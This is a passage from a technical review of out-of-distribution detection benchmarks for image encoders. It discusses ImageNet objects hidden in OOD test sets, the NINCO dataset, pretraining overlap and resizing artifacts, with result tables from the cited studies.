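| Beard style | 0.606 | 0.942 |

The features contain information about expressions, hair and beards, but k-NN makes little use of it. A high score for detecting new kinds of object may therefore be a poor guide to performance on other anomalies. Comparing k-NN with the linear classifier overstates the harm from irrelevant features, though, because only the linear classifier was trained on labelled anomalies.

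Larger encoders need not be worse under this theory. It keeps the shift Δ fixed, but a better encoder may increase it. Doubling the number of features reduces the gap by a factor of √2, and a 19% larger shift is enough to offset that. This fits the results for DINOv3, whose larger versions were much better at detecting classes similar to the known ones.

*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) concludes that a detector should use the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one. This is hard without knowing what the anomaly will be. When Reiss and colleagues held out one car model as the anomaly, k-NN with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 0.879. Fine-tuning the network on car-model labels raised this to 0.968, but fine-tuning it on viewing-angle labels lowered it to 0.671.

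Deliberately altered images can also weaken feature-based detectors, even those that use billion-parameter CLIP models, as Adaloglou and colleagues found.

### Known objects in the OOD test sets

Some of a detector's apparent mistakes are correct decisions, because many OOD test images contain objects from the ID classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of several test sets used with ImageNet-1K and ignored unclear cases.

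| OOD test set | Images with an ImageNet-1K object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% |

Sometimes the classes overlap. For example, Places has a class for hayfields and ImageNet has one for hay. In other cases, a known object merely appears in the picture, such as a plate next to a table knife or a zebra in a picture labelled "striped".

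OOD test images that also contain ID objects can make a better model look worse. In one example, a photograph of a flying fox, an OOD class, has oranges, an ID class, in the background. A ViT recognised the oranges and the detector accepted the image as ID, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 misclassified the image as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the detector rejected it, which counted as a success.

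FPR95 is hard to interpret on Places because about 59.5% of the test images contain known objects. A detector that rejected every truly OOD image and accepted 95% of the images with known objects would have an FPR95 of about 0.595 × 95% = 57%. DINOv2 with k-NN had an FPR95 of 42.8%, and the CLIP method by Peng and colleagues had 32.1%. Both must have rejected many images containing known objects, so CLIP's lower figure doesn't clearly make it the better detector. The same calculation gives about 19% for ImageNet-O, which is another reason to doubt the very low result that Zhao and colleagues report.

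Treating every Places image as OOD because it comes from a different dataset is reasonable if the aim is to detect a change of source. But researchers usually present these results as evidence that a detector finds new classes, and some Places images show hay, which is already an ImageNet class.

### How NINCO avoids the problem

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", to contain only truly OOD images. They chose 64 classes, 35 of them from an existing collection of wildlife photographs, and compared each with dictionary definitions of the ImageNet classes. They left out Sumatran orangutans because ImageNet's orangutan class could include them, but accepted northern elephant seals because they don't belong in its sea lion class.

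The researchers then inspected every image themselves, with a ViT's top five guesses shown to remind them of the 1,000 classes. They removed any image that was unclear or contained a known object, even a partly visible one. This left 5,879 images. The researchers average FPR95 over the classes so that large classes don't dominate.

Some detectors rank differently on NINCO than on the older test sets. For one pretrained ViT, the Mahalanobis distance replaced ViM as the best detector, and the relative Mahalanobis distance rose from sixth place to second.

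The best detector also depends on pretraining. The table shows average FPR95 on NINCO for three ViT-B models, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K labels.

| Pretraining | Highest softmax probability | k-NN | ViM | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 73.6% | 69.4% | 60.0% | **57.1%** |
| ImageNet-21K labels | 51.9% | 62.7% | 32.6% | **27.5%** | 31.2% |
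| CLIP | 61.9% | 57.0% | 51.7% | 52.7% | **50.5%** |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helps detection far more than CLIP pretraining, although the CLIP model is slightly more accurate on ImageNet (86.6% against 86.0%). k-NN beats the softmax probability with the CLIP model but does worse than it with the other two. All three models are classifiers, so the ranking may differ for frozen encoders.

NINCO's averages can hide failures on particular classes. Even the best combination in the table accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, often confusing them with sea lions. The two animals can be told apart, since a ViT classifier trained on ImageNet-21K labelled 92% of these images as fur seals. A similar ViT-based detector may do well on average but miss the animal a user cares about.

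Bitterwolf and colleagues chose the 64 classes to be varied and difficult rather than sampling unfamiliar objects at random, so the average can't predict how many OOD images a deployed system will miss.

### Objects the encoder has already seen

An object can be new to the task but present in the encoder's training images, like a bicycle when the in-distribution set contains only cars. Detecting it is a success for the system, but weak evidence that the detector would detect an object unlike anything in those images.

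Oquab and colleagues selected DINOv2's training images partly for their resemblance to ImageNet, so its training data probably includes many of the kinds of object used as OOD in ImageNet tests. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), which introduced ImageNet-O, warns that the test becomes trivial for models trained on ImageNet-22K, the larger dataset that ImageNet-O's images come from. Ding and colleagues' results suggest this is exaggerated, because their best detector for a ViT trained on ImageNet-22K labels still missed about a third of the ImageNet-O images.

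Exposure to the test images during pretraining may still raise detection scores. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found a jump in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of that test's images, although the models' accuracy on ImageNet-1K hardly differed. But pretraining on ImageNet-21K also gives a model more varied features, which could help with classes it has never seen.

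To separate these explanations, Bitterwolf and colleagues split NINCO into 55 classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and nine that don't. The table shows by how many percentage points pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered FPR95 when the detector used the Mahalanobis distance.

| Model | Overlapping classes | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 33.8 | 24.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 14.2 | 28.3 |

Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial overall difference between how much pretraining helped on classes that overlap with the pretraining labels and on those that don't. The ViT gained more on the overlapping classes, while the ConvNeXt gained more on the others. Nine classes are too few to rule out an effect of overlap, but pretraining clearly also helps with classes outside the pretraining labels.

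Familiarity can even make detection harder. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) took encoders pretrained on ImageNet-1K and trained a linear classifier on each one's frozen features, with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ID set. The familiar OOD images were new photographs of 30 ImageNet classes. The unfamiliar ones were shrunken photographs from LSUN, a large collection of scenes such as classrooms and bridges. The table shows the AUROC for two ViT-S encoders, with the highest softmax probability as the detection score.

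| ID set | Pretraining | LSUN scenes | Familiar ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Labels | 0.931 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | DINO | 0.869 | 0.800 |
| CIFAR-100 | Labels | 0.739 | 0.895 |
| CIFAR-100 | DINO | 0.782 | 0.566 |

Familiar classes are easier to detect than LSUN scenes with the encoder pretrained with labels, but harder with DINO. Miyai and colleagues explain that training on labels gathers each class into a compact group, which is unlikely to fall inside the region that the new classifier assigns to an ID class. DINO's features for a class are more scattered, so some of them may fall inside such a region. Miyai and colleagues report that CLIP has the same weakness.

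The proposed remedy is to apply a detector such as k-NN directly to the encoder's features, without using the classifier's boundaries. The objection therefore applies less to the label-free detectors that already do this.

The two OOD sets also differ in content and resolution, so the experiment doesn't isolate familiarity. A better test would pretrain the same encoder twice, once with the OOD classes and once without. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels* (2021) avoids the issue by leaving ImageNet, which it used for pretraining, out of its CIFAR-10 tests. Leaving out pretraining data is much harder when the encoder was trained on hundreds of millions of web images.

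### Traces of resizing

Many tests with CIFAR as the ID set use larger photographs as OOD images, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The simplest way to shrink an image is to keep some pixels and discard the rest. Shrinking a photograph from 256 pixels wide to 32 this way keeps one pixel in eight in each direction, so a thin black line either disappears or stays completely black. Averaging each block of pixels would turn the line faint grey. Discarding pixels therefore leaves jagged edges and noise, which a detector can pick up without recognising what the picture shows.

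*CSI* (2020) found such noise in the popular resized versions of LSUN and ImageNet. A score based only on image smoothness detected these test sets surprisingly well but failed on versions the researchers had resized more carefully. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) found large differences in detection scores between several methods of resizing LSUN. The simplest method gave unusually low false positive rates.

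*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) still tests on resized scenes, using images from the scene datasets LSUN, Places and iSUN reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. Such results may be sound if the resizing was careful, but readers can't judge that unless the paper states how it was done.

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley and colleagues avoid this shortcut by shrinking the images in their small-scale tests to 32 × 32 pixels and then enlarging them to the encoder's input size, so that ID and OOD images have the same limited detail. This can't remove every difference in how the datasets were collected, and it also discards fine detail that a detector could legitimately use.

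### Tests that are too easy

Some tests are too easy to show which encoder is better, even with careful resizing. Barkley and colleagues use six pairs of small-image datasets, and four of the pairs include CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. On all four, even the smallest DINOv3 has an AUROC of at least 0.998 with the Mahalanobis distance. DiffPath, an older detector that uses a diffusion model instead of a frozen encoder's features, also reaches at least 0.998 on the three pairs with CelebA as the ID set.

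Averaging over such pairs hides large differences between models. Switching from the small DINOv3 to the large one raises the average AUROC on the six pairs by only 0.014, from 0.977 to 0.991. The same switch raises it by 0.180 on SSB-hard and NINCO, with 200 ImageNet classes as the ID set.

Easy pairs are still useful for finding serious faults, such as the failure of pixel likelihood on house numbers. A diffusion model's likelihood has an AUROC of only 0.105 when CelebA is the ID set and house numbers are the OOD set.
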